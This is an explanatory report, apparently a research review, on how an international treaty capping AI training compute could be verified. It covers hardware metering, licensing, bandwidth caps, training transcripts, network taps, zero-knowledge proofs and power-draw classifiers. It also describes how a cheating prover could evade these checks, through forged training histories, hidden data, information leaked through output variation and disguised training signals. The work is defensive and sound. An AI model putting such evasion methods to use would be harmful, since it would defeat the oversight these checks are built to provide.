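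A more secure meter needs a new chip. A design by James Petrie would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that this is too few transistors per circuit, since protection against physical attack also takes space.

Counting each chip's work is not enough to measure the size of a training run. One H100 performs 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, which is far below any threshold in law. It would take some 320 chips working on the same model for that long to violate MIRI's draft. The meters would therefore have to record which chips worked together, and the verifier would have to combine the totals without counting the same work twice.

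*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that figures such as total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, provide too little information to catch covert development, even when they are accurate. This objection applies less to a ceiling on computation, such as 10^24 FLOP, than to rules about how a model may be trained or used. A ceiling can be checked against an accurate total, but that total still has to be assigned to the right model.

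### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence. The owner can load the licence as a file, so the chip needs no permanent internet connection.

The chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing body. That body signs the number together with an allowance, such as an amount of computation, and sends both back. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory, adds the allowance to its balance and deducts from the balance as it works. Since each random number works only once, the owner cannot load the same licence twice. When the balance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops. In a scheme from RAND researchers, described by Ansari, the chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand, which controls access to some features of Intel's processors, is a commercial precedent.

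A licence limits training only if it allows few enough operations. If the 10,000 chips in the example renewed their licences monthly and ran at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^25 FLOP before the next renewal, ten times MIRI's ceiling. To keep the whole cluster below that ceiling, each chip's licence could allow only 10^20 FLOP, which the chip would use up in less than three days. Shorter licences expose cheating sooner, but they also mean that an administrative mistake could quickly halt a hospital's or a bank's computers. After expiry, the RAND scheme would still leave the cluster with the capacity of 100 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over nine months.

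The licensing body would also need another way to learn what the chips were doing, because a chip uses up its allowance at the same rate whether it is training a banned model or answering customers. The body would also be able to shut chips down remotely, which is why some proposals require the approval of several governments. Ansari rates such joint control as speculative and notes that nobody has built a prototype.

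Petrie's version of licensing requires a new chip. A firmware version could build on the H100's existing secret key and secure boot, but the RAND researchers warned that these features do not protect the chip itself from physical attack.

### Caps on bandwidth

Metering and licensing limit how much a chip computes, while a bandwidth cap limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a pod of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The pod could still run a finished model for customers, because questions and answers are small. Even if it produced 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it would send out only 0.4 megabytes a second.

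Training across many pods requires far more traffic. Each pod processes different data and calculates its own adjustments to the model's parameters, called gradients, which the pods must then combine. A full set of gradients is as large as the model, or 810 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. Sending it once over a link of 1 gigabyte a second would take 13 and a half minutes, but a run that had to make a million updates in 90 days would have less than eight seconds for each.

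The cap's effect depends heavily on its details. One proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the US Commerce Department, would limit traffic between chips outside an approved pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. If that limit applied to each chip separately, a pod of 128 chips could together send up to 128 gigabytes a second, and one set of gradients would take about six seconds, which is nearly fast enough. Ansari found no published analysis of which limits would prevent frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing.

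Better training methods also weaken any cap. Ansari cites research showing that developers can spread large-scale training over links with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. That saving would cut the 13 and a half minutes in the example to about eight seconds, so the run could come close to its schedule again. Generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning is inference, so pods could also do that and send the results to another site. A pod can train a model on its own, though 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

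Altering cabling and network equipment could impose a cap on chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access for inspectors and continued monitoring, but no access to anyone's code. Ansari rates such external limits as near-term and a cap built into the chip as speculative. External limits are also easier to inspect because cables are visible, unlike a chip's internal settings.

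### FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine many of these functions in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to monitor how the AI chip is used. A secure enclosure would protect the equipment from physical tampering. The designs would be open source so that rival states could examine them. The parties could update the rules after the chips were in use.

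This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and encrypt the data that leaves the chip. Two chips could then cooperate only if their guarantee processors had set up a shared connection, so the processors would control which chips form a cluster and could add up the cluster's FLOP. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical part of the series, covers this kind of counting, logging, automatic scanning of workloads and ways for developers to declare a computation in advance.

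Suppose a developer declares a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a set of data. The guarantee processors could hash the data to confirm that it was the declared set, compare snapshots of the chips' memory with the declared program, and record the total compute used. Depending on the rules, they might sign a report at the end or refuse to let the run pass the agreed limit. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase its secret keys, and some versions would disable the chip permanently. Without the keys, the chip could not sign a valid report, and the verifier would notice that the report was missing.

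Mathematics alone could provide some of this verification. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a policy essay that supports the new hardware, says such methods are still "egregiously expensive" for AI.

The enclosure puts the defences in one place, which makes them easier to strengthen but means a single flaw could defeat them all. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip down. He quotes the designers, who were confident that some variant was technically feasible but expected early versions to compromise on security. They also gave up their original idea of fully automatic checks on the chip, partly because states would see it as a violation of sovereignty.

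In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) nevertheless expect the technology's most distinctive advantages to be in international governance. A national regulator can send in auditors and take a company to court, so it has less need for evidence that a chip's owner cannot forge.

### How long would it take?

Published estimates vary with how much of the chip has to change.

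| Mechanism | What it needs | Published development time | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Chips already sold, from the H100 onwards | Available now | Near-term for commercial versions; requires R&D against states |
| Metering with existing counters | Firmware change | No separate estimate | Requires R&D |
| Metering with dedicated circuits | New chip design | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | Requires R&D |
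| Offline licensing | New chip design; perhaps firmware for a weaker version | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | Requires R&D |
| Bandwidth cap outside the chip | Chips already sold, with altered networking | No separate estimate | Near-term |
| Bandwidth cap inside the chip | New chip design | No separate estimate | Speculative |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips | Extra processor | Under 2 years to design and test | Requires R&D |
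| FlexHEG with strong physical security | New or redesigned hardware | Several years | Requires R&D |

The estimate of 18 months to four years comes from Aarne and colleagues, who assumed that leading chip companies would do the work. They allowed another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough to matter. If the companies began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, owners would still have many older chips without the new functions, and an agreement would need other ways to deal with them.

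Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of research. They thought one version of FlexHEG was an exception, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. On that estimate, a well-funded team that started immediately would have finished by late 2026, but funding was modest. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on the commentator's blog Forecasting AI Futures, reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from two philanthropic funders in November 2024 and that an early prototype worked in a demonstration that month. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the whole approach as requiring R&D.

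Delay could make it harder for a government to require new functions in AI chips. This is easiest while only a handful of factories make the chips, and Ansari doubts that production will stay so concentrated. China is investing heavily in its own factories. If it could make enough advanced chips at home, the United States and its allies could no longer ensure that new chips had the agreed mechanisms, because China would have to agree to build them in.

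### What companies were building in 2026

Lucid Computing is one of the few companies whose main product is evidence of this kind. According to Nexithon Technologies' newsletter article *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), it has fifteen employees and closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November 2026. Its software issues an "AI Passport" for each AI system a customer runs. The company's *Technical Glossary* defines the passport as a signed bundle of the model's inputs and outputs, the decisions of automated safety checks and the attestation evidence from the hardware.

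Lucid Computing's product page, *Lucid Developer Platform*, promises users cryptographic proof that AI agents are running "exactly as promised", with no data logging or tampering. The product was in private alpha, an early invitation-only trial. Attestation can show that a machine started a particular program, but someone has to read the code to know whether that program logs data. The promise therefore goes further than the company's own technical guide, which says users must trust the list of approved measurements on that point.

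Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding test, for which the company is fitting equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to support claims about where the computing takes place, how the operator uses it and which model is loaded. A small added module starts before the server and checks the server's firmware, while trusted execution environments attest to the software and the model. Another device compares all the evidence with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt, without keeping a copy of the traffic.

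The institute will try to break the system, and Lucid will not see its test plan beforehand. Both sides agreed in advance to publish the results, including failures. One target is to estimate the chips' computation from their power use to within 10%. The project is a better test than most of the field has had, but it is due to take 18 months and has not yet produced results. Until it does, the only evidence that the combined system works is Lucid's design documents. Lucid itself calls the system "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale it from 16 chips to 100,000, and it cannot detect chips that do not have it installed.

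Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* takes a different approach. The hardware engineering firm is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that records network traffic and re-runs some of the work to see whether the results match. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar but complete system, using equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. The prover would commit to records of its work before knowing which ones the verifier would sample. Several machines of different designs would then recompute the samples, so a hidden flaw in one maker's chips would probably be noticed. The AI chips that did the original work would not have to attest to anything.

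## Can a verifier check a declared training run without repeating all of it?

Repeating a whole training run would show whether the prover had described it truthfully, but a government that checked every run this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. The practical alternative is to repeat a small random sample. The prover hands over a record of the run that it cannot change afterwards, and only then learns which parts the verifier will test. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an inspection scheme around this idea, and later researchers have built on it. (Chinchilla is a language model from the company DeepMind.)

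### Snapshots and training transcripts

Under Shavit's scheme, firmware would briefly freeze each chip at random moments, copy the slice of the model in its memory to the prover's storage, and save a hash of that slice on the chip. The timing must be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load a false model just before each snapshot.

The prover would also keep a *training transcript* of every run. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings (including the random seed that fixed the starting parameters) and the checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved during training. At first the verifier would receive only hashes of the transcript. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and ask the prover which transcript accounts for each one.

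To test a transcript, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one on the declared data, and compares the result with the later one. A slice of a large model contains millions or billions of numbers, and the data and settings determine them almost completely. Shavit therefore thinks it plausible, but does not prove, that a prover could not find a second, innocent-looking transcript that led to the same numbers.

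Every chip used in a banned run would store snapshots of it, so inspectors would need to find only one of those chips. If an owner has 100,000 H100s and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average, Shavit calculates that inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For the whole world, assuming 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, he estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

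A lower limit requires more inspections. By the same formula, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 7,600 inspections a year for the owner of 100,000 chips, and about 2,300 inspectors worldwide. The guarantee also covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the limit doesn't show that the prover went on to exceed it.

The scheme depends on firmware that can find the parameters in a chip's memory, and on chips that protect that firmware from their owner. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to tell such a job from training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt a fraction of the chips, so the guarantee would cover only the chips the prover let the verifier monitor.

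### How a false transcript could pass

Shavit's idea of re-running training segments comes from *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle who owns a model. Only the company that trained a model should have its intermediate checkpoints, so a thief who copied the final version could not produce a convincing record of its training.

Other researchers soon produced false training histories that passed verification. Most of the weaknesses came from choices the original method left to the prover. A prover could choose starting parameters that looked random but were close to the final model's, or arrange the data so that training moved in a chosen direction. The verifier also tested only some segments, and its rule for choosing them could miss the false ones.

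Verifying a training run is harder under an arms-control agreement than in a dispute over ownership. Someone who steals a model has only the finished model and wants to spend less than it cost to train. A state that has trained a banned model knows the true training transcript, and might be willing to pay for a second run to hide the first.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to close these gaps by having the prover calculate the random seed from a hash of the entire data set. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so changing a single document changes both. The prover can therefore no longer search for a convenient starting point and then invent data to suit it.

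They also found a test that needs little computation and no re-run. A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on comparable new text, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier can therefore score a checkpoint on 1% of the data declared for the preceding segment and look for the advantage. If the prover invented the checkpoint or trained on something else, the advantage will be missing. With this sample, the new tests use 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, that would take 130 chips for the same period.

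Choi and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated four kinds of cheating. The new test detected a transcript that joined two different runs, another with artificial checkpoints in place of real ones, and segments that left out as little as 5% of the declared data. The same fading advantage appeared in public models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

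The test could not detect extra data, because verifiers cannot score a model on text they do not know about. Choi and colleagues instead detected it from the model's parameters. When they added 50% more text to one segment, or 5% more in the form of computer code from GitHub, the parameters moved unusually far during that segment, and a re-run ended with different parameters. They concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

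How much this gap matters depends on the rule. A small amount of hidden data adds little computation, so it hardly affects a limit on FLOP, but it could defeat a ban on training with, say, instructions for making weapons. Reinforcement learning is a larger gap for both kinds of rule. The model generates its own training data during the run, so the prover cannot commit to the data in advance, and the protection against invented histories does not apply. This matters more now that developers use more of their computing for reinforcement learning.

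### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a fraction *f* of a transcript's segments is false and the verifier re-runs *n* segments chosen at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

> P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, 459 checks give a 99% chance of finding one. The number rises quickly for smaller amounts of cheating:

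| Share of segments that is false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a given share of banned work, the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the transcript. MIRI stresses that the same few thousand checks would therefore do for a small data centre or a huge one. But a treaty that caps training limits the amount of computation, and a run of a given size is a smaller share of a larger cluster's work. A banned run of 10^24 FLOP is 3.2% of what the example cluster does in 90 days, and 141 checks would find it with 99% probability. In a cluster of a million chips, the same run is only 0.03% of the work, and the verifier would need about 14,300 checks for the same probability.

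The length of each segment determines how much of the run the verifier has to repeat. If a run has a million updates and the prover saves a checkpoint every ten, there are 100,000 segments, and 459 checks repeat less than half a percent of the run. If the prover saves only 1,000 checkpoints, the verifier has to repeat more than a third of the run for the same assurance. Saving checkpoints often takes a lot of storage, since each one can fill terabytes. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick a long segment and the prover re-run it, saving more closely spaced checkpoints. The verifier then picks again from the shorter segments between them, and the process repeats until the segment is short enough to check.

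The formula also assumes that a check never misses a false segment. If a skilful forgery has a 50% chance of passing a check, the verifier needs 919 checks instead of 459. If one in a thousand honest segments fails because of a technical fault, 459 checks have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. MIRI warns that a cheater could blame a real violation on such a fault, but that a verifier who treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

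### Why honest re-runs differ

Repeating a training run exactly as declared, on the same data, usually produces slightly different parameters. Chips round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order, and the differences compound during training.

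The verifier can accept a declared checkpoint if its own re-run ends within some margin of it. To calculate the error, the verifier divides the distance between the two endpoints by the average distance the two runs travelled from their common start. If the parameters moved 10 units during a segment and the re-run ended 0.2 units away from the declared checkpoint, the error is about 2%. Choi and colleagues repeated honest runs several times to see how large this error normally is. A narrow margin would lead the verifier to accuse honest provers, but widening it makes it easier for dishonest ones to hide small changes.

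The other answer is to remove the differences by making the work exactly repeatable. MIRI argues that a prover could do this by recording the type of chip, the model's exact parameters, how the software divided the model among the chips, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together. Naci Cankaya, who wrote MIRI's draft, has built software that reproduces a chip's rounding exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters. It is a proof of concept that he has not optimised for speed. It covers inference, whereas in training many more chips combine their results at every step.

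### Compute accounting

Sampling tests only the work in the prover's records. To look for work that the prover left out, the verifier can take the capacity of the declared chips and subtract the verified work and verified idle time. The remainder is capacity that has not been accounted for.

Here is an invented example for 1,000 H100s over 30 days, in chip-days (one chip working for one day):

| Entry | Chip-days |
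|---|---|
| Capacity of the declared chips | 30,000 |
| Verified training | −21,000 |
| Verified answers to customers | −6,000 |
| Verified idle time | −2,400 |
| Unexplained remainder | 600 |

At 40% utilisation, a remainder of 600 chip-days amounts to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of MIRI's ceiling. That is tolerable for one cluster of this size, but a government that could pool the remainders of 100 such clusters would have 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the ceiling. A verifier therefore has to add up the remainders across a whole country.

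The entry for training is the hardest to get right, because a verifier cannot learn from re-running samples how many chip-days the work required. Suppose the operator could have finished the declared run in 17,000 chip-days but reported 21,000. The extra 4,000 would be enough for 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than MIRI's draft allows for further training of an existing model. The underlying problem is estimating the best utilisation a given job could achieve on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list among the open research challenges.

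A verifier also needs evidence that machines declared idle are idle. MIRI describes a method in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a model, and then requests random pieces of it with a deadline too short for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. Filling the working memory of a group of connected servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. Amodo has run early experiments with this method, but MIRI knows of no demonstration that an outside probe can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Power meters can also be used to estimate activity, but, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out, they cannot confirm that the declared work ran.

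Regulators who trust cloud companies' records could already keep a simpler ledger of computing use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies tell the US Commerce Department twice a year how much computing each customer used. They would calculate the totals with the hardware formula and support them with billing and usage records. The companies would probably also need to share information, since a customer could divide a large run among several of them. Rival states could not rely on these reports, because a government could order its own cloud companies to falsify them.

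### Evidence from the cables

Shavit's snapshots come from the prover's own chips, which rival states might not trust for the reasons given in the previous section. MIRI's alternative collects evidence from the network cables. A passive optical splitter, two glass fibres fused together, copies the light passing through a cable. It contains no electronics, so either side can check it with a microscope.

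The system would work as follows:

1. The splitters copy all traffic between a group of AI chips and the outside world. A simple device attached to them, a *network tap*, hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover receives a copy of everything the tap sends, recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else has leaked out. It also keeps the original traffic and a list of what each stretch contains.
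3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must bring the matching traffic, along with the model and settings that produced it, to a sealed room inside the data centre.
4. Computers in the room check the hashes, repeat the work and report whether it matches and complies with the rules.

If the prover cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the test outright. If the traffic matches but repeating the work gives a different result, the parties have to investigate.

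*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (ICML 2026) gives the tap a more detailed design. Cankaya is its first author too, so the two proposals are not independent. To keep a prover from hiding messages in the packets' addressing information or in the gaps between packets, the gateway in this paper would also replace the free fields with random numbers that both sides had generated together, and send packets on a fixed schedule.

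Cankaya and his co-authors estimate how much data a prover would have to store for a data centre with 100,000 AI chips serving customers at full capacity. On very pessimistic assumptions, the prover would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year, enough to fill about 45,000 hard drives. The drives would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

So far the researchers have built only a simulation in Python. It handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Faster hardware exists for each part. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic. But nobody has assembled the parts into this gateway or had a skilled attacker try to defeat it.

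The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden computation from leaving the data centre, though it would do so imperfectly and would not stop the computation itself. Because a model's honest answers vary slightly from one run to the next, a prover could hide information in the variation. In the worst case, a fully used centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a large one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable computation would prevent most of this leakage, so the rounding problem affects security as well as fairness. The gateway also depends on the prover having no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio link.

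Both designs suit inference better than training. A few hundred chips can answer customers on their own, so a tap on their outside link captures every question and answer. In a training run, most of the traffic travels over the internal links between thousands of chips. According to MIRI, the taps could either surround the whole training cluster or sample the internal links. Amodo is still testing whether optical splitters work at the speeds needed for internal links. Taps around the cluster would miss most of the evidence, and the verifier would depend on the prover's checkpoints to divide the run into pieces small enough to repeat.

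### Repeating the work without seeing it

Anyone who re-runs a segment needs the model, the data and the code, which companies and governments guard. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep them safe. Shavit proposes a mutually trusted data centre, a small set of chips that both sides have inspected, with no connection to the outside world. The prover first hands over only hashes of its transcript. Later it loads the real transcript into the trusted centre, where the chips confirm that it matches the hashes, repeat the chosen segments and report whether they passed. The same centre could run other tests, such as measuring the finished model's abilities.

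Such a centre needs chips that can reproduce the prover's training, which may be difficult if the prover uses unusual or secret hardware. Both sides must also trust that the chips contain nothing hidden. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to MIRI they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

MIRI's sealed room would avoid the need for a single trusted machine. It would contain at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each from a different supply chain. All three would receive the same inputs and repeat the same work, and no result would leave the room unless they agreed. A side that does not trust fast AI chips could still use them for the heavy calculation. A small, simple computer would give the AI chip the inputs but not the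 prover's claimed answer, then compare the results itself, so a compromised chip could not fake a match.

The room has to be much more secure than the rest of the data centre, because it holds the prover's secrets and the verifier's programmable machines together. Even a few leaked bits could matter, and a malicious computer could leak one by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties would need to agree on how many failures to tolerate. The room might be as small as three racks of servers, which would make strict guarding affordable.

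Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the room, because the prover could generate them on its own computers without revealing the model or the data. MIRI treats this as a fallback for when generating the proofs takes less computation.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems into three classes by what they prove. An inference proof shows that a particular model produced an answer from a given input. A training proof shows that the developer carried out every update correctly on the declared data. An audit proof shows only that the training or the finished model has some property, such as a certain score on test data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training proofs take far more computation than inference proofs because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and randomness is often involved.

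*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that Kaizen, a system that proves each training update, needs 882 seconds per update for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by today's standards. At that rate, a run of a million updates would need 28 years of proving on the same equipment. Fine-tuning takes less time to prove if the developer trains only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leaves the large model unchanged. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step took about 17 seconds to prove, or 47 hours for 10,000 steps, and a laptop checked the final proof in less than 0.2 seconds.

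The system in *zkLLMPoT* takes 41 to 59 seconds, however long the training lasted, and can handle models with about a hundred times as many parameters as earlier systems could. Its proof certifies how well the finished model performs on chosen inputs, but does not show how much computation went into the model. It could therefore support a claim about a model's abilities, but not a claim that a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP.

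Slow proofs are more useful if the verifier checks a random sample. One system needs 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. MIRI calculates that 100 such chips, in a data centre of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the centre's answers were false. Sampling would also help with training. At Kaizen's speed, proving 459 random updates would take less than five days, compared with 28 years to prove them all. That figure is for a tiny network, and nobody has shown the equivalent for a frontier model. The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips round decimals, and researchers have not yet found an efficient way to reproduce that rounding in a proof.

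### How far each method has come

Most of the demonstrations involve small models and researchers who were not trying to deceive a real inspector.

| Method | Furthest point reached | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots logged on the chip | Shavit's design | Designed only |
| Re-running segments of a transcript | Trials on a GPT-2-sized model | Shown on real hardware, at small scale |
| Testing checkpoints against the declared data | Trials on models with up to a billion parameters | Shown on real hardware, at small scale |
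| Compute accounting for a whole cluster | Calculations and early memory experiments | Designed only |
| Network taps on AI data centres | A software simulation; similar taps serve stock exchanges | Designed only |
| Mutually trusted data centre or sealed room | Plans by Shavit and MIRI | Designed only |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Proofs for small networks and adapters | Shown on real hardware, at small scale; designed only for frontier runs |

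Larger trials can begin before there is a treaty. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs and help one another test the transcripts. This would reveal whether re-running segments works on a frontier model, which the published trials have not tested, though it would not show that a company had trained nothing else.

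## Can power measurements reveal undeclared training?

Undeclared training on known chips uses electricity, even though it leaves no transcript for a verifier to test. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* shows that total electricity use sets only a loose upper bound on hidden work, though the bound is much tighter once the verifier can re-run the declared work. The pattern of use over time reveals more, because training and inference draw power differently. In 2026, researchers tested whether a verifier could use this difference to find hidden training.

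### Where the rhythm comes from

During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange their gradients, and then start on the next batch of data together. Their power draw rises while they calculate and falls while they wait for the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which this cycle lasts about one second and power drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. The example cluster of 10,000 H100s draws up to 7 megawatts, so its power draw would swing by about 2 megawatts every second.

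Inference has no such shared rhythm. A server first processes the whole prompt in a short burst of heavy calculation, called prefill. It then produces the answer one token at a time in a stage called decode, which depends more on memory speed. Servers add new requests and drop finished ones at every step, so the peaks and troughs in power use blur together.

A single chip's power draw also differs between training and inference. Training includes a step that inference lacks, the optimiser update, in which the software adjusts the parameters after each backward pass. During this step the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

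### A sensor the prover does not control

AI chips measure their own power draw, but the prover's software reads the measurements and could invent them or replay figures from a day of permitted work. A verifier can bypass that software by clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the chip's supply cable. A hidden function in the chip could not change the coil's signal without changing the current the chip draws.

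Another advantage of separate sensors, according to Baker and colleagues, is that their designers can concentrate on security, whereas chipmakers often give up some security for speed. The drawback is that the verifier has to infer from outside what the chip is doing, which leaves room for error and evasion. Inspectors also need access to the site, and the sensor needs protection against tampering.

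### Two ways to read the signal

Scher and Thiergart described two approaches in 2024. In the first, the verifier runs labelled examples of training and permitted work on its own chips and fits a classifier, a program that learns to tell the two apart. It then applies the classifier to the prover's chips. This works only if the classifier is still accurate on a different set of chips, and its developers can prepare it only for ways of disguising training that they have thought of.

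The second approach is a signature check. The prover declares everything its chips will do, and the verifier records the power signal of each kind of declared work on the prover's hardware. The verifier then flags any later signal that does not resemble the recordings. It needs no examples of training, and a cheating prover has to make training look like a particular declared workload, which is harder than making it look unlike training. But the check depends on the recordings, which the verifier makes on machines the prover runs.

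### What the classifiers achieved

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power supply cables of one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to classify each recording as AI or non-AI work, and then to classify the AI work as training or inference.

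The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current about ten million times a second, but accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many samples, so a verifier could probably use cheaper equipment. One weakness is that their inference recordings covered only prefill, whereas a real service also generates answers.

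In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own readings instead. They recorded nine values every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected 1,404 runs, some on eight-chip servers, across nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate. When they tested it on a type of chip left out of the fitting, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work.

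The classifier wrongly marked 3.06% of non-training work as training. At a site where 100,000 chips were all serving customers, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment. The result also assumes that nobody has falsified the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say a deployed system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the values, signed messages to carry them, and secure boot for the monitoring software. Cloud companies have an easier task because they control the machines their customers rent and can read the values themselves.

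Both teams also tested their classifiers on training they had disguised. Detection fell sharply for some disguises the classifiers had not been fitted to, though in Gargiulo and Kulp's study a second test restored it.

### The signature check on one chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is the first published trial of a signature check that uses an outside sensor. Kimpson clamped a coil to the supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Everything else counted as undeclared, including ordinary training and training disguised in five ways.

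The trial worked as follows:

1. Kimpson cut the recordings into windows of five seconds and described each one with 25 numbers, such as how the signal's strength was spread across frequencies.
2. A program called an isolation forest learned what declared work looks like from 680 windows, less than an hour of recording. It divides the data at random until each window stands alone. An unusual window takes fewer divisions to isolate and gets a higher score.
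3. A second set of declared recordings fixed the threshold, at the score that 5% of those windows exceeded.
4. On a separate test day, the monitor scored a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five in a row were above the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, disguised or not. On the test day, Kimpson mixed short episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. Over 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm.

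These figures have some weaknesses. Kimpson measured detection of most disguises on recordings also used to develop the check, so only the test-day results come from fresh data. None of the disguises adapted to the detector. The margin was also narrow: the hidden run that came closest to honest work had a lowest score of 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour generating answers, which a commercial data centre does for much of the day.

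An alarm from a signature check means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A prover who forgot to declare a weather simulation would look much the same as one training a banned model.

### A recording the prover can corrupt

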